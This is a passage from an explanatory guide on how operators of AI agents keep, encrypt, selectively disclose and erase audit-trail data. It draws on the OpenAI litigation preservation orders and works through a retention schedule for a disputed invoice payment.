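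Customers with zero-retention agreements were not affected, because OpenAI had no stored logs to preserve. This supports the argument for storing little, since a company can keep a promise to delete data after 30 days only if no court intervenes before then.

The publishers then asked for a large sample of chats. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million after removing identifying details, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so it didn't include the chats saved from deletion in 2025.

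OpenAI had proposed searching the sample and producing only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The court insisted on the whole sample, partly because chats that didn't copy the publishers' articles were also relevant to OpenAI's defence. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem with their first set of transcripts.

Removing names and account details also has limits, because a reader may still recognise somebody from the combination of illnesses, employers and family details described in the chats. The court relied on both de-identification and a protective order restricting who could read the logs.

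### The model provider's copy

An operator that loses a model input may be unable to recover it from the company that runs the model, because that company may already have deleted it. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives OpenAI's published default retention period for API data as 30 days, or zero under a zero-retention agreement. Providers set these periods and can change them. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for five years if they allowed training on them, or 30 days if they didn't.

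Even while the provider's copy exists, investigators can't use it to recover a sentence the filter deleted, because the provider receives the text after the operator's own sanitizer has run. Zero retention also applies only to the provider's systems, not the operator's. Features that store files or conversations have to keep data to work, so an operator should check which features its agreement covers.

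Darinor recommends that operators with little storage hash the whole model input and save in full only the parts that are hard to reconstruct, mainly retrieval results and memories. Those parts are also the most likely to contain details about other people, so operators subject to the GDPR also need a schedule for deleting them.

### Keys that the operator can destroy

Deleting one email from an archive is difficult if the archive has backups or uses write-once storage. A common solution is to encrypt each item with its own random key and keep the keys elsewhere. To erase the email, the operator destroys its key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. For the company described earlier, with 1,000 tasks a day and 1,000 transfers per task, 32-byte keys would take up about 12 gigabytes a year.

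The keys need backups too, since losing them would destroy the evidence. If those backups are kept for 30 days, an "erased" email may still be recoverable for that long. The keys must also be independent. The Agent Flight Recorder showed that destroying a key does not erase the data if someone can recompute the key from a master secret.

Destroying an encryption key may not count as erasure in law. France's data protection authority, writing about blockchains in 2018, said that making data practically inaccessible comes close to the effect of erasure but isn't strictly erasure. It is safer to delete the encrypted text as well, wherever the storage allows it.

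Copies that the agent made are a bigger problem. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in data derived from it, and that a deletion request may reach only some of the places it should. Destroying the key to the supplier's email won't remove the account number from a summary or from the agent's long-term memory. To find those copies, the operator needs provenance records that link the texts, the same records an auditor uses to trace a failure.

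Encrypting the text separately also leaves the log intact. The tombstones in Sharif's method break the hash chain, because each has a different hash from the entry it replaces. Each tombstone therefore stores the old entry's hash, and the checking software accepts the mismatch. But the next entry also contains that hash, so a dishonest operator could copy it into a tombstone, replace any embarrassing entry, and attribute the deletion to a privacy request. An auditor should ask to see the request behind each tombstone, or compare the log with an earlier copy held outside the company.

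### Separate readers and incident holds

The operator can also restrict who reads the text. Engineers might see times, tool names and filter rules, while an investigator would need a case number and a second person's approval to open an email. This reduces casual snooping and the damage from one stolen password. The company is still storing personal data, though, and a court can order it to produce that data. Emergency access tends to become routine unless someone reviews how often people use it.

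Many operators combine a short default retention period with a hold, which suspends deletion after an incident. US federal courts already require a company that should expect a lawsuit to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. A hold saves only records that still exist, so the default period has to be longer than it normally takes someone to notice and report a problem.

A 30-day retention period would be too short for the invoice. The agent paid on 8 June, but the invoice wasn't due until 30 June, and the supplier had no reason to complain before then. The text would have disappeared on 8 July, only eight days after the due date.

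### Showing one field of a record

Sometimes an outsider needs only one fact from a record. The police may want the criminal's account number but have no use for the rest of the email. The harness can prepare for this by hashing each field *i* separately with its own secret random value *r*ᵢ:

*c*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, nameᵢ, valueᵢ)

The company signs the list of hashes, puts it in the log, and stores the random values and the fields themselves elsewhere. To disclose the account number, the company gives the police that field and its random value. The police recompute the hash and find it in the signed list. They can't guess the other fields, even short ones, because they don't have their random values. SD-JWT, a format for digital credentials, works this way. The Merkle proofs described earlier do a similar job for whole records.

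The proof shows that the field belongs to the record, but the company still chooses which fields to show. It could disclose the account number and withhold the field recording that its staff never phoned the supplier. Disclosing the names of all the fields would at least let a reader see what is missing. Somebody also has to divide the text into fields beforehand, which is easy for a sentence that a sanitizer has already cut out but hard for a long email whose importance nobody has yet recognised. A judge may still want the whole document, as OpenAI found.

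### A retention schedule for the invoice

The company in the example pays in pounds, so suppose it is in England. Data protection law there has much the same rules on minimisation, storage and erasure as the GDPR. The AI Act probably doesn't apply to the company's agent, but the Act's six-month period is still a sensible length of time to keep the text.

| What the company stores | Default period | Reason |
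|---|---|---|
| Invoice and payment confirmation | Six years from the end of the financial year | Tax rules |
| Audit record without the text: times, filter rule, keyed hashes, approvals | Six years | The usual time limit for contract claims in England |
| Original email E17, filtered copy E17-F, and everything else in the model input for the payment | Six months | Gives the supplier more than five months after the due date to complain |
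| Text from tasks in which the agent changed nothing outside itself | 30 days | Short checks of quality and security |
| Working passwords found in retrieved text | Not stored | A label is enough for most investigations, and a thief could use the password |

The retention period depends on what the agent did with the text. If the company deleted unrelated messages after 30 days, it might delete one that had been in the model input for the payment, and nobody could then replay the decision. The company therefore keeps everything in that input, except passwords, for six months.

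Here is how the schedule would work in practice:

1. On 8 June the harness encrypts E17 and the other texts with separate keys and sets their deletion date to 8 December.
2. On 8 July the model provider's copy expires, if its terms allow 30 days.
3. On 15 July the supplier complains. The records manager places a hold on the payment's texts and their keys, any memories or summaries drawn from them, the filter version and the mail server's log. The hold names case 52 and has a review date.
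4. In September the person who signed the supplier's email asks the company to erase her data. The company replies within a month that it needs the email for the dispute, and erases her details from an unrelated memory.
5. In February the parties settle. The six months have already passed, so the company lifts the hold and destroys the keys, along with the derived memories and summaries. The audit record stays, without the text.

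The gap between six months and six years is a risk the company takes deliberately. If the supplier first complained in January, the company would have only the audit record and its hashes to work from, unless the email was still in the company's own mailbox.
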